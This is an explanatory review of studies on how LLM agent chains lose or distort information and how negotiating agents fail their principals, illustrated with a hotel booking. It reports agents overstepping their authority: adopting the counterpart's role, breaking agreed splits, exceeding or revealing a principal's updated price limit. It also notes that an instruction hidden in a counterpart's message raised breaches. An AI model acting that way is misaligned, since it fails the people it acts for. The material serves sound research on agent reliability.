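On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words. The city's name was in every final version, and sums of money and quantities also survived well. Quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt disappeared within one to three steps in half of the chains. A councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" was among the details at risk. The model could not restore the lost details when it prepared the last message for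 a human reader.

Much of this loss follows from the instruction, since a 50-word version cannot hold 26 details, and a reader who wants only the important parts might be satisfied with it. The changes in certainty are harder to justify. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners, in tones ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the texts started up to 4.8 points apart and ended within 0.6 points of each other, at about 4.4, as hesitant texts became firmer and overconfident ones became milder.

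As a result, the last reader in a chain of agents cannot tell a guarantee from a guess. Whether the hotel's agent had written that a late arrival was "guaranteed" or "possibly fine", the message might read as "late arrival is generally available" after enough retellings. Ghafouri and Ferrara's readers did not notice the problem either, and rated the relayed texts as more credible and more polished than the originals, although they remembered fewer facts from them.

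### Copying and rewriting

The instructions in these experiments gave the models different amounts of freedom. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) tested how much this matters by repeating a published telephone game with 15 agents. The original instruction told each agent to pass on the message "as accurately as possible" in its own words. The researchers removed the demand for accuracy in a second version and asked for as much inaccuracy as possible in a third. They measured how similar in meaning each message was to the first.

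Similarity fell faster without the demand for accuracy. The paper reports no significant difference between agents with no instruction about accuracy and agents told to be inaccurate, but this result is too uncertain to show that agents distort as much by default as they do on purpose. The estimated difference between those two versions was 0.044, four times the 0.011 between the accurate version and the one with no instruction. It missed significance only because the measurements varied more.

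Strong models barely distort messages when they have to copy everything. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote short briefs about invented projects, each containing twelve facts such as an owner's name, a deadline or a prohibition. Six models in a row each had to restate the complete brief from the previous message. To score a message, a strong model answered twelve questions about it, and software compared the answers with the known facts.

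When DeepSeek V4 Flash relayed the messages, at least 97.3% of the answers were correct after six handoffs in every message format. Accuracy was 100% when the agents wrote in prose and were told to keep every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. Having each agent do some analysis before passing on the brief made the messages 24% to 53% longer but changed accuracy by no more than 1.8 points.

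The result was very different with a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, which still had 61% to 82% of the answers right after six handoffs, depending on the format. A simpler measure, the share of facts whose exact wording was still in the message, shows how the formats compare for the small model (in percent):

| Format of the message | After one handoff | After six handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact exactly | 94.7 | 81.5 |
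| Prose, with no such instruction | 87.3 | 70.7 |
| Form with six fixed fields (JSON) | 84.2 | 80.0 |
| Lines with a subject, a relation and an object | 83.0 | 64.5 |
| List of labels and values, with labels the model chooses | 72.5 | 59.3 |

The form with fixed fields lost many facts when the small model first filled it in, but few after that. Zeng suggests this is because each fact then has a stable place in the next message. Exact prose still preserved slightly more facts after six handoffs. At the measured rates, the form would preserve more after nine or ten, but Zeng did not test chains that long. The study compared only two relay models, which differ in maker and hosting as well as size, so it cannot show how strong a model has to be.

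Chen also tested DeepSeek V4 Flash in an experiment with workplace rules, and its summaries left out so many rules that other agents often broke them. Chen's summaries had to be very short, while Zeng's messages had to be complete. The same model can therefore relay information nearly perfectly when it copies a message but badly when it has to choose what to leave out.

Zeng makes a similar argument about earlier reports of collapse. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026), the accuracy of a chain of planning agents fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, but each stage had to transform what it received. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that models can have difficulty using even complete messages, so an intact message doesn't guarantee a good decision.

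Strong models lose content when the task requires them to rework a text. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave models documents and reversible edits to make. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then a fresh session had to merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger. The researchers chained ten such pairs of edits, for a total of 20 steps, and repeated this for documents from 52 fields of work.

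After 20 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. These were among the best models in spring 2026. On average, all 19 models preserved about half. Each session received only the current documents and some others on the same topic that the edits did not require, so an error in one step became part of the source for the next. The errors were few but serious, and the models did not point them out.

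The type of document made a large difference. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models lost almost nothing, but models did worse on ordinary prose and on specialised formats such as musical notation. Four models lost another six points on average when they used tools to edit files directly, though the surrounding software was basic. Laban, Schnabel and Neville designed a scoring formula for each type of document, so the scores are not simply the share of words that survived.

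### An error that arrives intact

Faithful copying can also preserve errors, which Zeng tested by planting one. After the third handoff, software replaced the name of a project's owner with one that did not occur in the brief, such as "Hassan Petrov" for "Felix Okafor". Three more copies of the small model then passed on the message. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format.

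The wrong name survived about as often as the correct name did in matching chains without the error, so the relay preserved right and wrong facts alike. The list of labels and values had the fewest surviving errors, but it was also one of the worst formats at preserving correct facts. The planted error did not detectably damage the other eleven facts.

Nothing else in the brief could have shown a reader that the name was wrong. "By 22:00" is the same kind of error, and a strong model at the front desk would probably have passed it on unchanged. If the note had also said that Ana's flight landed at 21:40, the agent would have had a reason to doubt the time. Zeng did not test whether models use such clues.

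### Later agents that can check for themselves

An agent that has its own evidence depends less on what it receives from other agents. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, tested this with 32 of Taiwan's 2025 recall votes on removing politicians from office. Three agents in a row rated a politician's removal from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). All three had the same background from Wikipedia and the politicians' Facebook pages, but only the first also saw ten social media comments, eight of which supported removal.

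The comments moved the first agent's judgment by 0.171 towards removal. The second agent received the first one's judgment and reasons but not the comments, and its judgment shifted by 0.105. The third agent's shifted by 0.078, so more than half of the original shift had disappeared after two handoffs. When all three agents saw the comments, the later ones stayed about 0.032 further towards removal.

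In 366 of 576 handoffs, the judgment an agent received differed from the one it had reached on its own evidence. The agent changed the judgment in 42% of these cases, and on average it moved about a quarter of the way back to its own view, rather than simply toward the middle of the scale. Corrections were larger when the disagreement was larger, which suggests that agents were checking the judgment against their evidence. But the study had no chain of agents without evidence, so Hsu and colleagues cannot show how much of the fading depends on having evidence.

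The first agent's reasons influenced later agents more than its judgment did. Later agents moved 0.097 from their own view when they received both the judgment and its reasons, 0.067 with the reasons alone, and 0.021 with the judgment alone. Only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons repeated a claim from the comments, so a person reading the messages would have found little trace of where the bias came from.

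The study concerns opinions, which have no correct answer. A later agent can also form its own opinion from general evidence, but only Ana's message contains her arrival time. The front desk could correct a wrong arrival time in the note only if it could read her message.

### Passing on what an agent has worked out

The facts in these experiments were all present at the start of the chain, but agents also discover things as they work, such as which approach fails or which questions a counterpart avoids. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu measures how much of these discoveries reaches the next agent.

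Liu built 56 small worlds with hidden rules, in which an agent reads a text screen and chooses actions. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move since starting it. If the agent does not complete the operation correctly within three moves of the start, the attempt ends. The agent has to work out these rules from what the lamps do and when the attempt ends.

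Each attempt is called a life and scores from 0 to 5. The layout and starting values change from one life to the next but the rules stay the same, so remembering a successful sequence of moves does not help. The names in the worlds are invented words, so a model cannot know the rules from its training. For each world, Liu also wrote a note of up to 300 characters that states all the rules. With this note, every model succeeded in nearly every life, so poor scores come from missing knowledge rather than an inability to use it.

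Liu compared four ways of playing eight lives in a row:

- Memory: one agent plays all eight lives and keeps its whole history.
- Relay: eight agents play one life each, and each receives only a note of up to 300 characters from the one before.
- Record relay: eight agents play one life each, and each receives the complete screens and actions of all earlier lives.
- Compaction relay: each agent plays from a 300-character note, but the agent that writes the next note can read the complete record.

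The scores below are averages over all the worlds, except for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which played only 31. The memory and relay scores cover lives five to eight. The memory agent's gain is measured against an agent with no information, and the last column gives the share of that gain that the relay did not achieve.

| Model | No information | Relay | Memory | Rules given | Gain lost in relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
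| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

All six models did worse in the relay. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain scored about as well as the memory agent did in its fourth life. For GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek, it scored as well as the memory agent did after two and a half to three lives. The chains kept improving, but more slowly than a single agent.

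### Summaries written from summaries

The four conditions make it possible to split the loss into parts. Let M be the memory score, R the relay score, F the score when agents receive the full record and C the score in the compaction relay. Then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

M − F is the drop in score from changing the agent, F − C is the drop from fitting the record into 300 characters once, and C − R is the drop from writing each note from the previous note. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, the scores were 4.24 for memory (M), 4.29 with the full record (F), 3.47 in the compaction relay (C) and 1.65 in the relay (R).

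Changing the agent therefore caused no loss, since a new agent that read the full record did as well as one that had played every life. Compressing the record once lowered the score by 0.82 points. Writing notes from notes accounted for 1.82 of the 2.59 points lost, or 70%. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, because Terra was also worse at summarising a full record.

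The 82% slightly overstates how well the remedy worked. Astra's memory agent scored 0.49 points lower than its new agents with the full record, and measuring from that lower score shrinks the total loss and so raises every share of it. Measured against the new agents, notes written from the full record closed 60% of the gap for Astra and 69% for Sol. Choosing the ten worlds with the largest losses may also have exaggerated the effect, because some of those losses were probably bad luck. Across all 56 worlds, Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points it had lost, or 61%.

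The relay may fall behind because its notes preserve correct rules well but rarely add missing ones or fix wrong ones. A rule that was correct in one of Sol's notes was correct in the next 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time, and a wrong one was corrected only 16% of the time. On the worlds with the largest losses, about two thirds of the claims in Sol's later notes described what had happened in a single life, and only 16% were rules that always held.

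Yibo Liu argues that an agent can discover some rules only by comparing several lives. An agent in the relay has seen one life and cannot tell which observations will matter, so it leaves out the ones that do, and the next agent has nothing to compare its own life with. The results fit this explanation. The relay lost 0.03 points on worlds that Sol's memory agent solved within two lives, and 1.01 points on worlds that the memory agent took five or more lives to solve or never solved.

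Stronger models also show this loss. Astra and Sol lost almost nothing on many worlds where weaker models lost a lot, but they lost heavily on harder worlds that the weaker models could not learn at all.

Better instructions for the note did not help much. Asking Sol to revise the old note instead of writing a new one raised its score on the ten worlds from 1.65 to 1.98, and asking for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open lowered it to 1.57. A longer note helped much more. With 1,500 characters, the ordinary relay scored 3.83, compared with 3.47 for a 300-character note written from the full record. The longer note has room for observations that nobody has explained yet. A 3,000-character note scored no higher.

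*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) found that in systems that split a task into stages, what one stage passes to the next matters more than how much it passes. It reports that such systems can lose up to 40 points of accuracy. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* adds that two reports of the same length and accuracy can differ greatly in how much work it takes to recover what they left out.

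Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This takes more storage but keeps the working agent's context small. However, the writer has to read the whole record each time. The records here covered at most seven short lives, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that doing the same for a long task would be slow and expensive. For long tasks, it might make sense to rewrite from the record only occasionally, or only before work passes to another agent.

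The worlds are small and artificial, and the models come from only two companies, so the loss may be larger or smaller in real work. Chains of people did better in a similar 2021 experiment. Players of unfamiliar video games left messages for the next player, and the chains learned about as fast as individuals who kept playing. But each player had two lives, and the layout did not change every time.

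### When a chain distorts

The number of handoffs matters less than what each agent has to do with the message. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost almost nothing over six handoffs when it had to copy everything, while Gemini 3.0 Flash lost most of an article's details when it had to choose the important ones. A small model distorts messages even when it only has to copy them. Stronger models distort messages when they are allowed to rewrite freely, have to rework a document, or write each summary from the previous one. In each case, the loss becomes permanent if later agents cannot see the source.

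No experiment varied all of these conditions together, so it is unclear which matters most. Access to the source is probably the easiest to change, and it also helps against errors that a strong model would pass on unchanged. For example, the hotel's agent could have attached the original message from Ana's agent to its note. The front desk's agent would then have seen both "by 22:00" and "after 22:00" and had a reason to ask before giving the room away.

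## Two agents negotiating for different people

The hotel's agent and the front desk's agent work for the same hotel, so neither gains anything from a wrong note about Ana's arrival. Ana's agent and the hotel's agent want different things, because Ana wants a cheap, refundable room and the hotel wants revenue. Ana's agent has to remember whose side it is on, keep to what the two agents agree, and follow Ana's wishes if she changes them. It can fail at any one of these and still get the other two right:

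- Loss of role: Ana's agent starts writing as if it worked for the hotel.
- Loss of commitment: the two agents agree on 175 euros with breakfast, and the hotel's agent then books the room without breakfast.
- Loss of an updated limit: Ana finds a cheaper hotel during the talks and lowers her limit to 160 euros, but her agent still accepts 175.

### Taking on the counterpart's role

Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term "echoing" for when an agent drops its assigned identity and takes on the language, viewpoint or aims of its counterpart. In one of their hotel conversations, the hotel's agent confirmed a room at $140 for a customer named John Smith. The customer's agent replied "You are all set, Mr. Smith!", confirmed the booking a second time and said the hotel looked forward to welcoming him. In a supply negotiation, the buyer's agent sent the seller's agent a sales proposal for 100,000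 battery cells at $3.20 each.

Each agent in the study had a role, a set of goals and a private scoring rule. In the published hotel instructions, the customer's agent has a budget of $150 a night. It gains a point for every dollar it saves and loses a point for every dollar above the budget. The hotel's agent earns ten points for completing a booking and a tenth of a point for every dollar of profit. The researchers paired each of 22 customer agents with each of three seller agents, for 66 configurations. Some of the customer agents used the same model with different reasoning settings. The researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations about buying cars, booking hotels and purchasing supplies, and also tested medical consultations between a patient's agent and a doctor's agent.

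GPT-4o then read every completed conversation and decided whether any message suited the counterpart's role better than the sender's. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o 91.1% of the time. The researchers describe the sample as 150 conversations, but their percentages fit a total of 90, in which people confirmed 39 of the 45 cases that GPT-4o flagged. On another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%, so the rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how common echoing is.

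Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations in all three commercial settings, while GPT-5 did so in 2% to 10%. The small Llama 3.1 8B echoed in only 11.5%, so a low rate did not require a large model. Some models' rates varied widely by setting. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply negotiations. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

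In the medical consultations, most models did not echo. GPT-5 echoed in 2% of conversations, the Gemini 2.5 models in 15% to 18% and Llama 3.1 8B in 30%. In one case, the patient's agent told the doctor's agent that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like". Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that a doctor's clear authority helps both agents keep their roles. That does not explain why Llama 3.1 8B echoed far more as a patient than as a customer.

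Customer agents echoed much more often than seller agents. The researchers think this comes from training, which teaches models to be helpful assistants. A seller's job resembles an assistant's, so a model in the customer's role has to act against that training. But they compared 22 varied customer agents with only three seller agents, which they had chosen partly because those models rarely echoed. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of models, and testing the same models in both roles would show how much.

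### Deals that close anyway

About 93% of the conversations ended in a completed transaction, such as a booking or a signed contract. GPT-4o judged only those conversations, so the figure does not show whether echoing makes a deal less likely. A company that counts only completed deals would not notice the echoing.

Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing produces worse deals. They report that results varied widely even within one configuration, but not how much of the variation came from echoing. In one of their examples, though, echoing saved the buyer $1,000. A dealer's agent offered a car for $35,500 and a backup camera for another $500. The buyer's agent, writing like a salesperson, replied that it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer's agent accepted.

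An agent can also pay too much while staying in its role. In the researchers' example of a customer that stayed in its role throughout, a Claude Sonnet 4 agent told the hotel's agent that $170 was pushing its budget, then accepted a room with breakfast at $175.

### Is length the cause?

On average, echoing began at turn 7.6, and conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns, compared with 8.7 for the others. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that echoing becomes more likely as a conversation gets longer, possibly because the instructions at the start lose influence.

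The difference in length is weak evidence that the risk is higher late in a conversation. A longer conversation gives an agent more chances to start echoing, so it would contain more echoing even if the risk were the same at every turn. The average starting point is stronger evidence. If the risk were constant, echoing in a ten-turn conversation would start at around turn 5 on average. An average of 7.6 suggests that the risk is higher in later turns.

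But the deal also closes late in these conversations. In several published examples, the agent slips just as the two sides confirm a booking. By then, the customer's agent has little left to do and has just read messages full of confirmations and offers of further help. An agent might slip in the same way if the deal closed at turn 3. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed, but when they did, it was at around turn 3 or 4. To distinguish the effect of length from the effect of closing, researchers would have to measure how many agents slip at each turn, separately for deals that close early and late. The study also capped conversations at 12 turns per agent, and most ended before ten, so it doesn't show what happens in exchanges of 50 or 100 turns.

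*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) offers some independent evidence on the effect of conversation length. It measured how closely the internal activity of a model playing a human user matched a pattern typical of the user's role. In 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, the match weakened as messages accumulated, whichever of four user descriptions the model was given. The assistant's messages came from a recorded conversation, so the model could not have influenced them. The weaker match is consistent with models finding it hard to keep up a customer's role, but it does not mean that the model started to talk like an assistant.

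### Remedies for echoing

Reasoning reduced echoing only slightly, and more reasoning effort did not reduce it further. Models echoed in 37.7% of conversations without reasoning, and in 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. When Shekkizhar and colleagues read the reasoning, they rarely found an agent checking whether its message suited its role.

Stronger prompts helped a little. The plainest version described the agent only as a customer agent booking a room. The most explicit one added that the agent was not responsible for the hotel's business success, revenue or occupancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two thirds of conversations with every version.

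The researchers also tried an identity refresh. Every few turns, software added a copy of the agent's role to the end of the agent's last message in its transcript, under a heading about reasserting its identity. The agents then copied the heading and the role into the messages they sent. In one example, the customer's agent told the hotel's agent that its reservation was confirmed, asked whether it needed anything else, and ended by saying that it was a customer agent. The refresh disrupted the conversation and did not fix the echoing.

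Having the agent state its role with every message worked much better. Each time, the agent filled in one field with a short description of its role and another with its message, and software passed on only the message. Echoing fell to 9% across 24 configurations of GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers could not test Gemini 2.5 this way for technical reasons, so the 9% excludes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest echoing rate in the main experiment.

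Reminders may still help, even though the refresh failed. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave agents private reminders that software inserted before a single reply and then deleted. The agents played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models rated how strongly each stretch of conversation showed the student's symptoms, from 0 to 54. The last column shows how much more slowly the rating fell with reminders than without them, once the reminders could take effect.

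| Reminder | Rating at the start | Rating at the end | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences telling the agent to remember its role | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| The full description of the role | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| An instruction about the behaviour that had faded | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

No reminder stopped the decline, and sending one only when the rating had dropped worked no better than sending one on a fixed schedule. The 87% probably overstates how well those instructions worked, because the model that wrote them could see the same ratings that Leins and colleagues used to measure the result. The friend in these conversations had no opposing interests, so a hotel's agent might have a stronger influence. Still, the results suggest that the identity refresh failed largely because the software made it part of the agent's own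 earlier messages, which agents imitate.

The format of the transcript can also contribute to echoing. In *SPASM*, Han Luo and Guy Laban (2026) simulated conversations between a client and an adviser, using small or older models in nine pairings. With an ordinary transcript, human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of the sampled conversations, depending on the pairing. Luo and Laban then had the software record who sent each message and label it "self" or "partner" for whichever agent was reading. Human reviewers found no echoing in any of the relabelled conversations. A model judge still flagged 3% to 24% of them, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on such judges.

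Relabelling may not reduce echoing in every system. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' software, the agent's own earlier messages already had a separate label, and agents still echoed. Unclear labels are probably one of several causes.

### A game with a shared stock

An agent that never forgets its role can still negotiate badly. Yao and colleagues measured this in their game of dividing a limited stock, where a pair that asks for too much scores zero. Each game lasts four rounds. Each agent has three private projects, a budget for the round, and up to five messages to exchange with its partner before both buy at the same time.

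In one game, the stock held 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. One agent's best project needed five wood and one stone, and the other's needed five stone and one wood. Each run of either project earned 9 points. Either agent could have earned 18 points by running its project twice if it had the whole stock to itself, while the two together could earn at most 19.

Yao and colleagues describe how far the agents' goals conflict with a ratio:

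compatibility = M / (V₁ + V₂)

M is the highest total the two can earn together, and V₁ and V₂ are what each could earn alone. In the example the ratio is 19 / 36, or 0.53, so the conflict is strong. A ratio of 1 means that both agents can have everything they want if they choose compatible plans.

The researchers ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, in every pairing, at ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Every model could solve these puzzles alone, so the pairs' failures were not due to weak reasoning.

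They also ran games in which the agents could not talk. The table shows the points each pair earned as a percentage of the best possible total.

| Compatibility | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 | 18.0 | 63.2 |
| About 0.8 | 29.0 | 75.3 |
| About 1 | 56.8 | 87.2 |

Talking more than tripled the result when the goals conflicted most, and it helped even when they did not conflict. The failures described below therefore reduce the benefit of talking, but removing the conversation would make the results much worse. The comparison without messages used only four games per condition and paired each model only with itself, but the differences are large.

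Pairs of different models often did better than pairs of the same model, which is mildly encouraging for agents from different companies. At a ratio of about 0.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini earned 79.8% of the best total, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Claude and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini.

### Sticking with the first plan

In about 13% of rounds, one agent told the other exactly how much of something to take, usually in the first message, before either had explained what it needed. In the first round of games where the projects never changed, the other agent followed about a fifth of these proposals exactly. Four in ten of the proposals it followed led to a result the pair could have improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such proposals most often (44%) and GPT-5 mini least often (21%).

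Accepting the first reasonable proposal saves effort, and people do it too. In Clark and Brennan's terms for conversation, these agents accepted a proposal before they had enough evidence that it suited them both. Agents also split a resource equally in 12.5% of rounds, and almost half of those rounds fell short of the best total.

Agents were slow to change a plan that had worked, even when a better one was possible. Yao and colleagues found that when a pair scored but could have scored more, and the projects stayed the same, the agents bought exactly the same things in the next round 29.2% of the time. The researchers call this stubborn anchoring. After a round in which both agents scored zero, they repeated their purchases only 0.6% of the time. When the software erased one agent's memory between rounds, anchoring fell from 40.7% to 15.9%, because that agent had to negotiate afresh.

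Hotel bookings end in a mediocre deal more often than they obviously fail. If Ana's agent accepts the first room it is offered and the price is under her limit, nothing will prompt either agent to look for a better one.

### Abandoning an agreed split

Of the two agents with the wood and stone projects, one proposed to take 8 wood and 2 stone and leave 2 wood and 8 stone for its partner, so that each could run its project once. The partner agreed and asked for exactly that share. The first agent then worked out its purchase from scratch, noticed that 10 wood would let it run its project twice, and asked for 10. Their requests came to 12 wood from a stock of 10, so both scored zero. In its private reasoning, the first agent recalled that its partner would take 5 to 8 stone "as discussed", but not that it had left 2 wood for the partner.

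In 15.7% of all rounds, the agents asked for more than the stock held. A model judge found that an agent had gone back on a public commitment in 41.7% of these rounds, compared with 7.4% of the rounds that reached the best total.

The judge's instructions covered both mutual agreements and clear one-sided statements, such as an agent saying it was likely to stay away from gold, so the 41.7% is not the share of rounds in which an agent broke a mutual agreement. The judge could also see whether the round had failed, which may have made it more likely to find a broken promise. On a sample of 40 rounds, its labels agreed moderately well with human labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

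It is also hard to tell forgetting from cheating. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own reward, and in a second example from Yao and colleagues, an agent openly went back on its own proposal in the last message. But cheating makes little sense if the partner keeps its side, because the round then fails for both. The agent that bought 10 wood lost 9 points by doing so. Yao and colleagues think agents fail to treat what they said in conversation as a limit on what they do next. Similarly, Zhu and Yuan found that models could often repeat standing rules while breaking them.

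### Showing both agents everything

The agents might have failed because each knew only its own projects. To test this, Yao and colleagues listed both agents' projects in each agent's system instructions and ran 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The table compares these games with 120 ordinary games between the same two models (all figures in percent).

| | Private projects | Projects visible to both |
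|---|---|---|
| Rounds that exceeded the stock | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| Points earned, out of the best total | 79.6 | 85.3 |
| Rounds that reached the best total | 52.9 | 50.0 |
| Rounds in which the agents misunderstood each other's situation | 37.5 | 1.0 |
| Stubborn anchoring | 23.1 | 46.7 |
| Rounds with an abandoned commitment | 14.8 | 13.8 |

Sharing the information almost eliminated misunderstandings and made the results somewhat better on average. But it did not help the agents find the best division, and they stuck with mediocre plans twice as often. Yao and colleagues explain that the agents settled on a plan early and then saw no reason to renegotiate. When projects are private, an agent can learn something about its partner in the second round that reopens the discussion, but this doesn't happen when everything is visible from the start. Fewer rounds also failed outright, and agents usually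 change their plans because of such failures.

The doubling comes from a small sample. Only half of the games kept the same projects for all four rounds, which leaves at most 180 pairs of consecutive rounds on each side of the comparison. The measure counts only the pairs in which the first round scored but fell short. The direction is plausible, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

Abandoned commitments hardly changed, because missing information had not caused them. The agent that bought too much wood already knew what its partner had agreed to take, and knowing more about the partner's projects would not have made it check the agreement before buying. A remedy would have to act at the time of purchase, for example by comparing the order with a written record of the agreed split. Yao and colleagues suggest this kind of support but did not test it.

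They tested two changes to the instructions with Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a small set of games with strongly conflicting goals. Telling both agents to start by sharing their projects raised the share of rounds that reached the best total from 20.7% to 28.8%. Telling them to think carefully about the other side's goals lowered it to 16.3%, perhaps because the agents lost track of their own plans.

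### A limit that changes during the talks

The agents in Yao and colleagues' game kept the same instructions throughout, but a real principal can change her mind. Dylan Zongmin Liu's *Faithful Delegates?* (2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test that includes such changes. Its standards come from agency law, which requires people who act for others to be loyal, stay within their authority and keep confidences, among other things. The test has 252 situations in which an agent negotiates matters such as refunds, rent and medical bills. Each situation has seven versions that differ in the counterpart's tactics.

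The counterpart's offers come from fixed rules instead of a model, so every agent faces the same opponent. The principal is simulated too, and the agent can put a question to the principal in private at any point. In one situation, a man called Ethan has a medical bill of $5,450 and gives his agent three instructions about price:

- it may agree to $2,650 or less without asking;
- it must ask him about anything between $2,650 and $3,600;
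- it must never agree to more than $3,600.

In 30% of the situations, the principal tightens the final limit at the third turn. Suppose Ethan lowers his limit to $3,200, and his agent later settles at $3,400. The original instructions would have allowed the deal, subject to Ethan's approval, but it breaks the current ones. Liu calls this a stale-mandate breach.

Liu tested 17 open-weight models. Of the agreements they reached after a limit had changed, 15% broke the current limit, including 13% that still satisfied the old one. Most of these failures therefore came from agents following the outdated limit rather than forgetting their role or ignoring limits altogether.

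The results do not show why. An agent may have overlooked the update, or noticed it but given more weight to the instructions at the top of its context. Chen and colleagues found that models also mix up current and withdrawn details when a single user changes a request, so the problem can occur without a counterpart. Negotiation may make it worse, because every offer made before the change is still in the transcript and looks as acceptable as it did then. In a tenth of the scenarios, no deal within the final limit was possible and the right choice was to walk away, so an agent eager to close a deal would do badly there.

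Breaking a limit was less common than revealing it. In 16 of the 17 models, the agent told the counterpart its principal's limit more often than it broke the limit. Liu measures the cost of this by calculating how much of the possible gain an agent secured:

gain = (v − r) / (v* − r)

Here v is the value of the deal to the principal, r is the principal's limit, and v* is the value of the best deal that a faithful agent could have reached. A deal at the limit scores 0 and the best possible deal scores 1. A simple program that followed careful rules averaged 0.70. When Liu added a sentence stating the limit to the program's messages, its average fell to 0 because the counterpart offered exactly that amount and held firm. Real counterparts often fail to exploit a revealed limit, so the drop to 0 is a worst case.

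Counting deals would again have missed most of these problems. Of the 13,755 agreements the 17 models reached, 48% involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality, ranging from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Depending on the model, agents reached the right outcome without any breach in 6% to 75% of scenarios, while the careful program did so in 92%. The counterpart's false deadlines and invented rules hardly changed the breach rate, but hiding an instruction to the agent in the counterpart's message raised it by 16 percentage points. Liu did not test the leading commercial models and switched off extended reasoning in the models that offered it, so the strongest agents may do better.

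Liu tried several remedies on one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Making the agent fill in a checklist of its duties before every action did not change its overall success. A long set of loyalty instructions reduced breaches, but also cut the share of conversations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%. A software check on every binding step, such as accepting an offer, reduced agreements beyond the principal's limit from 4% of episodes to none, and unauthorised steps from 12% to 2%. The agent still revealed private information about as often as before, because the check did not read its messages.

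Such a check would catch a 175-euro booking after Ana lowered her limit from 180 euros to 160, but only if the software had received the new limit.

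## How small losses add up over many turns

Ana's agent can lose a constraint at any turn, through a summary, a handoff or a tempting offer. Her negotiation took about two dozen messages, so even a small risk at each turn could leave few of her constraints intact by the end. How many remain depends on how often the agent loses constraints and how often something restores them.

### Twenty turns with four constraints

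Suppose that each of Ana's four constraints has a 98% chance of surviving any one turn, a figure invented for illustration. If the risk is the same at every turn and the losses are independent, one constraint survives n turns with probability 0.98^n, and all four survive with probability 0.98^(4n). After 20 turns, these probabilities are about 0.67 and 0.20, so the agent would break at least one of Ana's constraints in about four out of five 20-turn bookings.

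An agent can also recover a constraint, for example by rereading Ana's request. Let a be the chance of losing a constraint in one turn, b the chance of recovering a lost one, and h(t) the probability that the constraint holds after t turns. Then

h(t+1) = (1 − a) × h(t) + b × (1 − h(t))

The probability that a constraint is still present settles at b / (a + b), where losses and recoveries balance. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.2, that is 0.91 for one constraint and 0.68 for all four together.

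| Turns | One constraint, no repair | All four, no repair | One constraint, with repair | All four, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

Without repair, every extra turn makes things worse. With repair, the length of the conversation hardly matters after the first ten turns.

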